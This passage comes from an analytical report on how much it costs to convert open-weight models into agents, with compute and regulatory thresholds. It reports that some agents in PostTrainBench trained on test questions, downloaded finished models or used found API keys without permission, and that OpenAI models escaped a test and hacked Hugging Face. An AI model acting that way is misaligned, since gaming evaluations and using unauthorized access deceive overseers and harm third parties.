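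However, the recipe does not follow from the paper's method. Under the recipe, a 32-fold increase in budget goes with 3.2 times as many environments, 2.5 times as many tasks, 1.6 times as many attempts and a model 2.5 times as large. The paper adds the four costs to get the total, so the total would rise at most 3.2-fold, leaving most of the budget unspent. The numbers would fit if the cost were the product of the four quantities, because 3.2 × 2.5 × 1.6 × 2.5 is about 32. The derivation also implies the opposite order, with the number of attempts growing fastest. The test with Qwen3-14B still shows that spending nearly the whole budget on attempts is wasteful, but the exponents are a poor basis for planning a larger project.

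Prices can also reverse the order of priority. Making a new environment by changing the tools or tests around an existing project helps about as much as adding tasks, but an environment costs 23 times as much as a task, so a developer with a fixed set of projects should buy tasks first. He et al. estimate that adding a new project is the best use of money only if it costs less than about $40, and they think that one with working tests probably costs more.

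Replacing real data with generated data also has limits as a way to keep costs down. The team mixed the two in different proportions to find the ratio at which the agent did 5% worse than with real data alone. That ratio was about nine generated to one real for environments, 3.4 to one for tasks, and only 1.4 to one for attempts. A generated environment has a built-in check because its code has to run, while a generated attempt can repeat the model's own mistakes.

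### The S-shaped curve

SERA's curve is steepest at the start, but reinforcement learning can begin slowly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which introduced a training recipe called ScaleRL, models the success rate with an S-shaped curve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added the work, gives the formula as

r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

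Here r₀ is the success rate before training, A is the ceiling and C is the computing used. C_mid is the computing needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

As an invented example, suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point of 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. Going from 250 to 500 GPU-hours adds 5.3 points, and each of the next two doublings adds 6.7. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 adds 5.3 points, and going from 4,000 to 8,000 adds 3.6. The number of doublings needed to gain a point therefore falls before it rises.

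In the formula, raising B or lowering C_mid gets a model to the same ceiling sooner, while raising A lifts the ceiling itself, which extra computing cannot do. These two kinds of improvement can look alike in a short run. A developer who compares two methods after a few hundred GPU-hours may choose the faster one and find out later that it has the lower ceiling.

The curve comes from more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, which would cost at least $800,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Most of its fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours. A full training run for the 9-billion-parameter Tmax agent may have taken little more than that, so a small project could finish before the curve becomes useful. The fitted scores also come from new problems of the same kind as the training problems, an easier test than an outside benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified.

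Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the curve's predictions less dependable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, they show mathematically that an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute can both approximate the same training process. When they predicted later results from earlier ones, the accuracy depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. The straight line has no ceiling, so the choice between the two makes the same difference here as it did for SERA.

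The choice of starting model can affect cost more than the score sought. In the ScaleRL experiments, a large mixture-of-experts model matched an 8-billion-parameter model while using one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Cutting SERA's cost to one sixth would mean giving up about six points.

### Paying at use time instead

A developer can also get a higher score by letting the agent try each task several times and choosing the best result. DeepSWE scored 42.2% with one attempt per task, 57.9% with 8 and 59.0% with 16. Together AI chose among the attempts using one model trained to recognize correct fixes and another that wrote and ran new tests. Zeng and colleagues raised their agent's score from 38.0% to 47.0% with 8 attempts and a selector that ran no code.

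These gains would be expensive to get by training. At SERA's rate of 2.4 points per doubling of spending, raising a score from 42.2% to 57.9% would take about 96 times the spending, or roughly $83,000 on the straight-line curve, the most optimistic of the three above. Seven extra attempts cost $0.91 per task at SERA's self-hosted rate of $0.13 per attempt, so the developer would have to run about 90,000 tasks before the extra attempts cost more than the training. This comparison is rough because it applies SERA's curve to another agent and leaves out the cost of the selector.

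The benefit of extra attempts also falls quickly. The first seven added 15.7 points at an assumed cost of $0.91 per task, while the next eight added 1.1 points for $1.04. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reports a way to make repeated attempts up to 17.4% cheaper on SWE-bench Verified, with equal or better scores. Within a single attempt, extending DeepSWE's context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens added no more than two points.

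The selector limits the benefit of repeated attempts. At least one of DeepSWE's 16 attempts was correct on 71.0% of tasks, but on 12% of tasks the selector passed over a correct fix and chose an incorrect one. Repeated attempts suit software because a selector can run tests and discard failed versions without harm. An agent that sends emails or makes purchases cannot do the task 16 times and keep the best result unless it practices in a copy of the real system.

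Training and repeated attempts provide some of the same improvement. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems by reinforcement learning. On most tests, the trained model solved more problems in one attempt than the original did, but fewer within 1,024 attempts. In a sample of 16 answers to each of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question also fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Training had made the model rely more on its preferred strategies and less on rarer ones that sometimes worked.

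This does not always happen. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the starting model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024 attempts. Training seems most likely to add something that extra attempts cannot on problems the starting model almost always fails. The model answered these problems in a single reply, so the effect on agents could differ.

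Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model on a few valuable tasks could make repeated attempts instead of spending tens of thousands of dollars on training. A company that handles millions of requests has more reason to train the model, because it pays for training once but for extra attempts on every request.

### Points are not equal steps

Each additional point on SWE-bench Verified means solving five more of its 500 tasks, but the tasks are not equally hard. DeepSWE averaged 42.2% per attempt, yet 29% of the tasks remained unsolved after 16 attempts. If it had a 42.2% chance on every task, 16 attempts would have solved virtually all of them. Its average combines tasks it solves reliably with others it can hardly solve at all.

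An agent can therefore improve greatly with little change in its score. If training raises the chance of solving a hard task from 0.1% to 1%, the agent is ten times as likely to succeed, but the task's expected contribution to the score rises by less than a hundredth of the task's full value. A small further improvement may later bring many such tasks within reach at once. The cost of gaining a point depends on how difficulty varies across the benchmark's tasks, as well as on how fast the agent learns.

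Researchers often convert scores to another scale to get smoother curves. He et al. tried fitting their laws directly to success rates, but the fits were poor. Fitting to the logarithmic loss worked better, but the choice of scale affects which gains count as large. On the logarithmic scale, going from 30% to 40% is more than twice as big a step as going from 80% to 90%. The second step is bigger if gains are measured by the share of failures removed, because it removes half of them and the first removes a seventh.

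The same problem appears outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the average score of agents trained from scratch did not rise smoothly with computing power. A version of Elo, the rating system used in chess, rose steadily with each doubling of computing power and allowed predictions up to 100 times beyond the measured range. A predictable rating helps a developer plan a budget, but it does not show which tasks the agent will be able to do.

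The cost per point also depends on the benchmark. SERA's best model cost about $7,200, including first attempts, and gained 25 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about $290 per point. The same training added only about two points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at more than $3,000 each.

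## How the cost of a given score changes over time

The cheapest method of training an agent to score 40% on SWE-bench Verified became three to five times cheaper between April 2025 and January 2026. The best-known figures suggest a fall of more than 95% in six months, but much of that comes from comparing different methods under different test conditions. In those figures, GPU time cost about $18,000 in July 2025 and $9,000 in November, while a run in January 2026 cost less than $1,000, including its training data. By then, anyone who only wanted a score of 40% could download a model that already exceeded it.

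### The price of a 40% score

All costs in the table are based on a price of $2 per GPU-hour. The "simple scaffold" is Cao and colleagues' common test setup, with a 40,000-token context.

| Date | Agent | Method | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter model | Fine-tuning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's transcripts | 40.2% as published, 38% in the simple scaffold | About $2,600 (calculated) |
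| July 2025 | DeepSWE | Reinforcement learning | 42.2% as published, 36.4% in the simple scaffold | $18,360 (calculated) |
| November 2025 | SA-SWE-32B | Reinforcement learning | 39.4% in the simple scaffold | $9,202 (calculated) |
| November 2025 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | None beyond Alibaba's own | 45.0% in the simple scaffold | $0 |
| January 2026 | SERA, 3,000 trajectories | Fine-tuning on GLM-4.5-Air's transcripts | 39.7% in SERA's own scaffold | $560 (stated) to $950 (calculated) |

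The cost fell from July to November because of better engineering, mainly SA-SWE-32B's faster scheduling and its search tool. The published scores understate this progress, because the cheaper agent scored three points higher than the earlier one when both ran in the simple scaffold.

The cost fell from November to January mainly because Shen and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model. But imitation was already cheap in April 2025, when SWE-smith's model learned from 5,016 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories. Generating the trajectories and training on them cost $0.52 per trajectory, or about $2,600 in total, a seventh of the cost of DeepSWE's GPU time three months later.

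The cost fell from $2,600 to $560 between the two imitation runs, a factor of 4.7 in nine months. The cost per trajectory fell by a factor of 2.8, mostly because the teacher was cheaper. The remaining factor of 1.7 came from SERA needing only 3,000 trajectories, which was partly due to the change of teacher.

The $560 figure makes SERA look too cheap next to SA-SWE-32B for two reasons. It leaves out the first attempts, which add about $390 if the developer trains only on second attempts, for a total of $950. SERA was also tested in the scaffold it was trained on, while SA-SWE-32B was tested without the search tool it had trained with. DeepSWE lost almost six points in the simple scaffold, and SWE-smith's model lost two. If SERA lost three points, 2.4 points per doubling of spending, the rate found earlier, implies that recovering them would multiply its cost by about 2.4. The total would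 then be about $2,300, a quarter of SA-SWE-32B's cost instead of a sixteenth.

Developers can spend less by paying for the teacher by the token. Shen and colleagues put the cost of the same 3,000 trajectories at $275 through Z.ai's API, again not counting first attempts. They warn that a provider can change its prices or the quality of its model without notice.

### Starting models that are already agents

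The choice of starting model now matters more than the training method. In the simple scaffold, Qwen3-32B scored 24.4% and Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model of similar size from the same company, scored 45.0%. This 20.6-point gap is larger than the 15 points SA-SWE-32B gained from $9,202 of reinforcement learning. Alibaba paid for Qwen3-Coder-30B's additional training, and anyone can download the model for free.

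Smaller models have improved in the same way. Shen and colleagues list a Qwen3-8B agent trained by reinforcement learning at 9.4%, and the same model trained with their own recipe at 31.7%. The newer Qwen 3.5 9B scored 46.2% before Ivison and colleagues trained it. The evaluation settings differ, but the gap of more than 14 points between the last two scores is too large to be noise.

Context length can still determine whether a free model meets a target. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, scored 37.3% with a context of 32,000 tokens and 59.2% with 128,000. A developer with enough memory for the longer context would not need to pay for training to reach 40%.

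The best open releases of late 2026 cost nothing to convert into general coding agents. Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as released, and Cognition notes that it had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for agentic coding. Its developer, Moonshot, trained a separate expert model for each combination of subject and effort level, then merged them into one. However, K3 is expensive to run. Two machines with eight B300s each would cost about $174 an hour at late November prices.

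Some releases and tasks still need paid training:

- **Harder tasks.** On Terminal-Bench 4, K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 21.5% to 55.8%. Cognition's further training closed little of that gap, so catching up would probably take much more than a routine run.
- **Work other than coding.** Mercor's starting model, with 397 billion parameters, solved only 16.1% of the office tasks in APEX-Agents.
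- **Private code and unfamiliar scaffolds.** A specialist for one codebase costs about $1,300 by SERA's method.
- **Base models.** A model that can only continue text needs much more training than one that already uses tools.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives an idea of how much data a base model may need. The paper proposes an extra training stage to prepare base models for agent work. Its evaluations then use supervised fine-tuning on about 430,000 trajectories, most of them from the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The trajectories cover software, command-line work, search, conversations with tools and office tasks. Generating and training on that many trajectories would cost about $80,000 at SERA's self-hosted rate, or about $250,000 at the rate estimated for CoderForge. Both figures are rough because neither rate is for GLM-5.2 or the models in the paper.

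If a rule allowed developers to release only question-answering models, people who wanted an agent with each new model's abilities would have to pay these costs again. Older agents would still be free to download.

### GPU rental prices

GPU prices have changed much less than training methods, and in 2026 they rose. Among the H100 prices quoted earlier, Sky-T1's cost implies $2.96 an hour in January 2025, SemiAnalysis gives contract prices of $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, and EconoTimes reported $2.74 for October 2026. These are different kinds of price, so the series is only a guide, but the contract price alone rose 38% in five months.

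List prices at Massed Compute, a GPU rental company, were close to that index. On October 8 it charged $2.73 an hour for an H100, $3.62 for an H200 and $1.35 for an A100 (Mills, 2026, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*). Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more than the $1.18 an hour that Luo and colleagues paid in early 2025.

Newer chips cost far more by the hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85 in late November. H100 and H200 prices also rose that week. The B200 price is 3.5 times the October price of an H100, so a B200 saves money only if it finishes the same work more than 3.5 times as fast. The 12-hour LoRA run on Kimi K3 would cost about $8,300 at the B300 price, compared with $4,600 at the $6 per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

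The SERA run that cost $560 at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $767 at $2.74. Higher GPU rental prices have therefore raised its cost by a little over a third, which is small compared with the savings from better teachers and starting models.

### Hosted training services

A developer can also avoid renting GPUs directly. Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, lets users write their own training method and spreads the training across many GPUs for them. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* works similarly for open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The customer writes the loop for supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and owns the resulting model, while Together AI runs the hardware.

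Cao and colleagues used Tinker to train one of their smaller agents, which reads a long document in pieces and carries a summary from each piece to the next. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA, using 32 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. Their software lets developers switch between Tinker and a local cluster by changing the configuration rather than rewriting the agent, so they can use a service without being tied to it.

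Whether a service is cheaper than renting GPUs depends on how busy the developer would keep them. SERA's training cost $0.056 per trajectory. If a trajectory fills the 32,000-token context and passes through training three times, it amounts to about 98,000 tokens, so training cost about $0.57 per million tokens at $2 per GPU-hour, or $0.78 at $2.74. A service that charges more than this can still save money if the rented GPUs would be idle half the time, because that would double their cost per token.

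The savings are largest for very big models. Holding Kimi K3's full training state in GPU memory takes 104 B300s, which would cost about $1,130 an hour even before training starts. A service can share such a cluster among many customers and charge each for the part they use. Customers also don't have to get the cluster working themselves. At the assumed $4,000 a week for an engineer, two weeks of that work would cost $8,000, more than many of the runs described so far.

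The customer of a hosted training service still has to find tasks, pay for the teacher model or the sandboxes, design the reward and test the result. CoderForge's data cost an estimated ten times as much as its training, so a hosted service would have reduced the total cost only a little.

### AI agents that do the training

AI agents can now also do some of the engineer's work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, one H100, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test. The benchmark uses four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests that cover math, science, programming, function calling, writing and health advice. The agent has to find its own training data and write its own code.

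In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. Claude first tried training on 203,178 examples, but that attempt timed out after almost six hours, 38% complete. It then switched to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing-file error that stopped the model from loading, and trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in API fees, plus about $26 for the GPU at $2.74 an hour.

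The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain may come from teaching the models the expected answer format, since the untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

The function-calling results are the most relevant to the cost of making an agent. In this test, the model is given a request and a description of a function, and must write a correct call. The base models did so 1.5% of the time, and hardly more often when given worked examples. After Opus 4.6 trained them, they averaged 75.9%. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own general-purpose version.

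Rank and colleagues put the GPU cost at up to $30 per model and test. API fees for Opus 4.6 add about $21 to $27. Teaching a small model to make single tool calls from nothing therefore seems to cost less than $60. These results do not cover the long sequences of calls that a software task needs.

Scores have risen since. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 27.8% for GPT-5.5, 29.5% for GLM-5.2 and 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on an updated version of the benchmark. The agents had a structured workflow and useful datasets downloaded in advance, but they worked on a less powerful GPU than the official one.

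Gao and colleagues also trained an open-weight model to do this work. They turned 281 tests, mostly from research papers, into practice environments and had leading models train small models on them. They kept 324 sessions in which the small model improved and the leading model avoided common mistakes, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without checking what had gone wrong. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these sessions, split into 1,240 trajectories, raised its score from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's.

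The 324 sessions lasted at most five hours each. With one GPU per session, they used at most 1,620 GPU-hours, or about $4,400 at the H100 price of $2.74 per hour. The teachers' tokens, the discarded sessions and the fine-tuning would add to that. Even so, turning an open-weight model into an agent that trains other models appears to cost an amount in the same range as turning one into a coding agent.

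A shorter version of the benchmark compares each result with the developer's official model:

reward = (trained score − base score) / (official score − base score)

The benchmark's reward is the share of the gap between the base model's score and the official version's score that the agent's version closes, limited to between 0 and 1. If the base model scores 20%, the official version 80% and the agent's version 50%, the reward is 0.5. Gao and colleagues' model averaged 0.53 across 12 combinations of model and test, up from 0.06 before fine-tuning. It had five hours on one GPU and could target the tests one at a time.

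Training for several tests at once is harder. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), agents prepared one model for six tests in 20 hours on one GPU. A language model lists possible data sources, processing methods, data mixtures and training settings, then proposes several complete recipes. A statistical model fitted to earlier trials picks the most promising recipe to run.

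With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the method raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 18.1% to 53.8%. An agent without the structured search reached 40.8%, and Alibaba's official version of the model scored 69.5%. Twenty hours on an H100 would cost $55 at $2.74 an hour. The trained model scored 94% on function calling, against 95% for the official version, but solved only 3.3% of AIME competition problems, against 53.3%. Cheap automated training seems to teach formats and basic skills much better than difficult reasoning.

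The 53.8% score may be slightly too high because it includes questions that were also used to select the model. During the search, Liu and colleagues scored each recipe on half of the questions in most of the tests, then evaluated the best version on the full tests.

The work of unsupervised agents also needs checking. Some agents in Rank and colleagues' study trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or generated data without permission using API keys they had found. A developer who paid for such a run without reading the logs could end up with a model much less capable than its score indicates.

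### A worked estimate for December 2026

Suppose a developer wants to turn a new 32-billion-parameter open-weight model into a coding agent. The model can already write valid tool calls but scores only about 24% on SWE-bench Verified, as Qwen3-32B does. The target is 50% with one attempt per task, a 32,000-token context and the SWE-agent scaffold. SERA's best model scored 49.5%, within noise of this target, after fine-tuning on 25,224 second attempts by GLM-4.6.

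In the low case, the developer downloads the trajectories that Shen and colleagues published, and their recipe works on the new model. In the high case, the developer generates new data and has to search for a recipe that works. In each case, training takes 0.028 H100-hours per trajectory, or 706 H100-hours in total.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Published trajectories: $0 | 50,448 first and second attempts at $0.1139: $5,746 |
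| Sandboxes for the data | $0 | 20 minutes per attempt at $0.33 an hour: $5,549 |
| Training | 706 hours at $2.74: $1,935 | 706 hours at $3.53: $2,493 |
| Run cost | $1,935 | $13,788 |
| With tests, failed runs and experiments | 1.5 times the run cost: $2,903 | 10 times the run cost: $137,880 |
| Staff at $4,000 a week | One week: $4,000 | Twelve weeks: $48,000 |
| **Total** | **About $6,900** | **About $186,000** |

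The hourly GPU prices are the transaction index and median advertised price from October 2026. The teacher's price is what Z.ai charged for GLM-4.6 in January 2026, and the sandbox price is E2B's rate for four virtual processors. The multipliers for repeating a recipe and for developing a new one are the earlier estimates. The sandbox time and the number of weeks are assumptions.

The search for a recipe accounts for most of the difference between the low and high cases. If the high case needed twice the run cost instead of ten times, its total would fall to about $76,000. GPU prices matter much less, since doubling them would add $2,900 to the low case. Staff time is more than half of the low total, so an AI agent that could run the whole job would save more than cheaper GPUs would. But the job is much larger than those in PostTrainBench, and the training alone would take almost four days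 on eight H100s.

This model may not be worth converting, since Devstral-Small-2 already scores 50.0% with the same context length and is free to download.

Both totals assume that a better teacher model is available. Without one, the developer would probably need reinforcement learning. SA-SWE-32B's reinforcement learning run cost about $12,600 in GPU time at October 2026 prices and reached only 39.4%.

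## Conversion costs beside pretraining costs and legal thresholds

Turning an open-weight model into an agent takes a tiny share of the computing used to pretrain it. For the academic software agents described earlier, the share is at most 0.5% and probably much less. The European Union and California decide which developers to regulate based partly on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Almost every reported conversion falls far below their thresholds, and Cursor's conversions are the clearest exceptions.

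### From GPU-hours to operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the operations in a training run. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of GPUs, L is the time in seconds, H is each GPU's theoretical peak in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak it achieves. The Commission puts an H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second, so an H100-hour is at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training the DeepSWE agent from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning took 9,180 H100-hours, or at most 3.3 × 10²² operations.

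The second method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Pretraining takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to change each parameter takes about four more. Qwen3-32B has 32 billion parameters, and *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Pretraining Qwen3-32B therefore took about 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion = 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 200 times DeepSWE's maximum.

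DeepSWE's real total must be much lower than its maximum, because GPUs approach their peak speed only when they have large blocks of arithmetic and the data is ready. An agent writes one token at a time, and the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory for each one, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Processing many attempts together spreads that delay across them but does not remove it. The GPUs also lose time to the waits described earlier.

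The gap was large for SA-SWE-32B, the cheaper agent trained from the same model. Cao and colleagues trained it for 125 steps of 512 attempts, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt, or at most 2 billion tokens in total. At two operations per parameter to process each token during an attempt and six to train on it, the run took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. The GPUs could have performed 1.6 × 10²² in the same time, so they ran at about 3% of their peak. The true percentage may be somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic that long texts require.

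Pretraining Qwen3-32B at 40% of peak throughput, the rate assumed earlier, would have taken about 4.9 million H100-hours, or $9.7 million at $2 an hour. The reinforcement learning for SA-SWE-32B took roughly a thousandth of that GPU time but only about one thirteen-thousandth of the operations. Reinforcement learning therefore looks even smaller relative to pretraining under a law that counts operations than it does in a comparison of costs.

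### A model with both stages disclosed

Few developers publish figures for both pretraining and later training. Engineering Group, an Italian technology company, published both for EngGPT2, which has 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. The company trained it from scratch on A100s, which peak at 312 trillion operations per second.

| Stage | A100-hours | Share of peak speed | Operations |
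|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Adapting to long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Mid-training on selected data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Below 10% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

Ciarfaglia and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about 250,000 GPU-hours and cost about €500,000, assuming €2 per GPU-hour. Post-training cost about €8,000 at that price and used 1.6% of the GPU-hours and 0.6% of the operations. Mid-training, which focused on reasoning, arguably belongs to the conversion too. Including it raises the shares to about 6% of the GPU-hours and 2.6% of the operations.

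These percentages are higher than those for Qwen3-32B mainly because EngGPT2's pretraining was short, at 2.5 trillion tokens. EngGPT2 was also post-trained for a simpler role than that of a software agent. It learned to follow instructions, hold a conversation and call functions, without the long practice tasks that DeepSWE had.

### Europe's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The European Commission considers someone who modifies another company's model to be a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification that took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model as an indication of such a change.

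A third of Qwen3-32B's pretraining compute is 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take 647,000 H100-hours at peak speed, 70 times as many as DeepSWE used. At 40% of peak speed, it would take 1.6 million H100-hours and cost about $4.4 million at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per H100-hour.

The Commission also leaves much of a project's computing out of the count. For an ordinary model, the developer counts only the computing that directly contributes to changing the parameters. For a model that may pose systemic risk, the developer must add the computing used to generate private training data, including discarded examples. In both cases, the developer can leave out evaluation, failed experiments whose results are discarded, the training of a teacher model, and the generation of publicly accessible data. Under these rules, a developer who repeated SERA's best run with its published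 trajectories would count only the training, an estimated 706 H100-hours. That is at most 0.04% of the computing used to pretrain Qwen3-32B.

A different threshold applies if the modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original model was trained with. For most models it is a third of 10²³ operations, or 3.3 × 10²², which is just above DeepSWE's theoretical maximum. Someone converting such a model could therefore come close to the threshold with about 90,000 H100-hours at 10.5% of peak, the rate measured in one of the large reinforcement learning runs described earlier. For models already classed as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a hundred times higher.

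In most cases, a modifier that crosses the legal threshold only has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The one-third test still appears to apply in December 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create fake nude images, but no change to the test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that the guidelines are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August, and its AI Office sent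 the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California's fixed threshold

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets an absolute compute threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents.

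AGORA's archived text, *California SB 53 September 2025*, leaves some doubt about whose computing counts toward the threshold. Its definition of a frontier model includes computing used for both the original training run and later changes, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. Someone who spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning another company's frontier model would be excluded under a narrow reading but subject to the law's basic duties under a broader one.

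The question may not arise yet for open-weight models. Kimi K3, one of the largest, has 104 billion active parameters. By the six-operation rule, it would need about 160 trillion training tokens to pass 10²⁶ operations, more than four times as many tokens as Qwen3 was trained on.

These definitions could change soon, because California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

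The table converts the thresholds into H100-hours at two speeds. The figure for Kimi K2.5 uses the earlier estimate of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for its training.

| Threshold | Operations | H100-hours at 40% of peak | H100-hours at 10.5% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, one third of Qwen3-32B | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 million | 6.2 million |
| EU, one third of Kimi K2.5 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million | 5.3 million |
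| EU, original computing unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 23,000 | 89,000 |
| EU, unknown, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | 8.9 million |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 70 million | 267 million |

### Company runs near the thresholds

A modifier passes the one-third test when its own work makes up more than a quarter of the model's total computing. By Cursor's account, its share was about three quarters for Composer 2 and 85% for Composer 2.5, so it passes by a wide margin for both. Their totals, including Moonshot's work on the Kimi base model, were earlier estimated at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the AI Act, a model above 10²⁵ is presumed to pose systemic risk, so the stricter duties would probably apply to both.

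Both totals are below California's threshold, though Composer 2.5's is only a factor of 2.5 below it, and the estimate could be off by about that much. Cursor's next model, with ten times the compute, would exceed the threshold, but Cursor is training it from scratch, so it is not a conversion. The revenue of Cursor's new owner would count toward the law's $500 million test because the law includes affiliates.

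Cognition has not published enough to show whether training SWE-2 from Kimi K3 took a third of K3's own training compute. If K3 took 10²⁵ operations and each attempt involved 100,000 tokens, Cognition would have needed about 40 million attempts to reach a third, costing around $33 million at the $0.82 per attempt estimated earlier. MiniMax's three-week run for M1 used about 258,000 GPU-hours. Even at peak speed, the GPUs would not have reached a third of even Qwen3-32B's training compute in that time. The test would not apply to MiniMax anyway, because it covers outside modifiers and MiniMax was modifying its own model.

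### Can a tool-only rule survive open weights?

The main objection to a tool-only rule for open-weight models is that outsiders can afford to turn a released model into an agent. Pretraining Qwen3-32B would cost about $10 million in GPU time, but the original developer has already paid for that. Repeating SERA's recipe might cost $6,900, including a week of an engineer's work. Once one group converts a model and publishes the weights, everyone else can get the agent for free, as they already can with SERA and SA-SWE-32B.

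Defenders of the rule can reply that cheap training runs produce modest agents, and that strong agents are available because their developers chose to release them. SA-SWE-32B gives this some support. It still scored lower than Qwen3-Coder-30B, which was free to download. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of online research, it took an average of 4.6 turns per question, up from 3.7 before its agent training, without finding many more answers.

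These agents were modest partly because their starting models were modest, which weakens this reply. A tool-only rule would matter most for a model that answers questions better than any available agent, and no published run has turned such a model into an agent. The closest case is probably MiniMax's M1, whose starting model was large and not yet an agent. Its reinforcement learning cost $534,700, which most hobbyists could not afford but many companies, criminal groups and governments could.

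It is also hard to distinguish a tool from an agent. Cao and colleagues list two models, SWE-Swiss and Kimi-Dev, whose developers trained them to follow a fixed sequence of steps: find the faulty code, repair it and test the repair. The surrounding program decides what happens next, and the model answers one question at a time. The two models' reported scores on SWE-bench Verified were 45.0% and 48.6%, both higher than DeepSWE's. When Cao and colleagues tried them as agents, both struggled to follow the instructions for calling tools. This supports the rule, because it shows that a model that answers well is not automatically a good agent. But someone can still write a program that gets much of the same work out of such a model, and a rule about the model's training would not prevent that.

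On this evidence, a tool-only rule would probably delay strong open-weight agents and raise their cost from nothing to between several thousand and several hundred thousand dollars. It would hinder individuals more than organizations, and it would work only until someone published a converted model. Existing agents would remain available, both for direct use and as teachers for new models.

To make the rule last longer, a government would have to regulate the people who modify models, and current computing thresholds are a poor way to identify them. The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original computing to change a model significantly. That may well be right, but SA-SWE-32B gained 15 points with less than 0.01% of the original computing. Lowering the threshold enough to include such runs would also include many harmless ones, because the count of operations is the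 same whether a developer trains a model to use a command line or to solve math problems.

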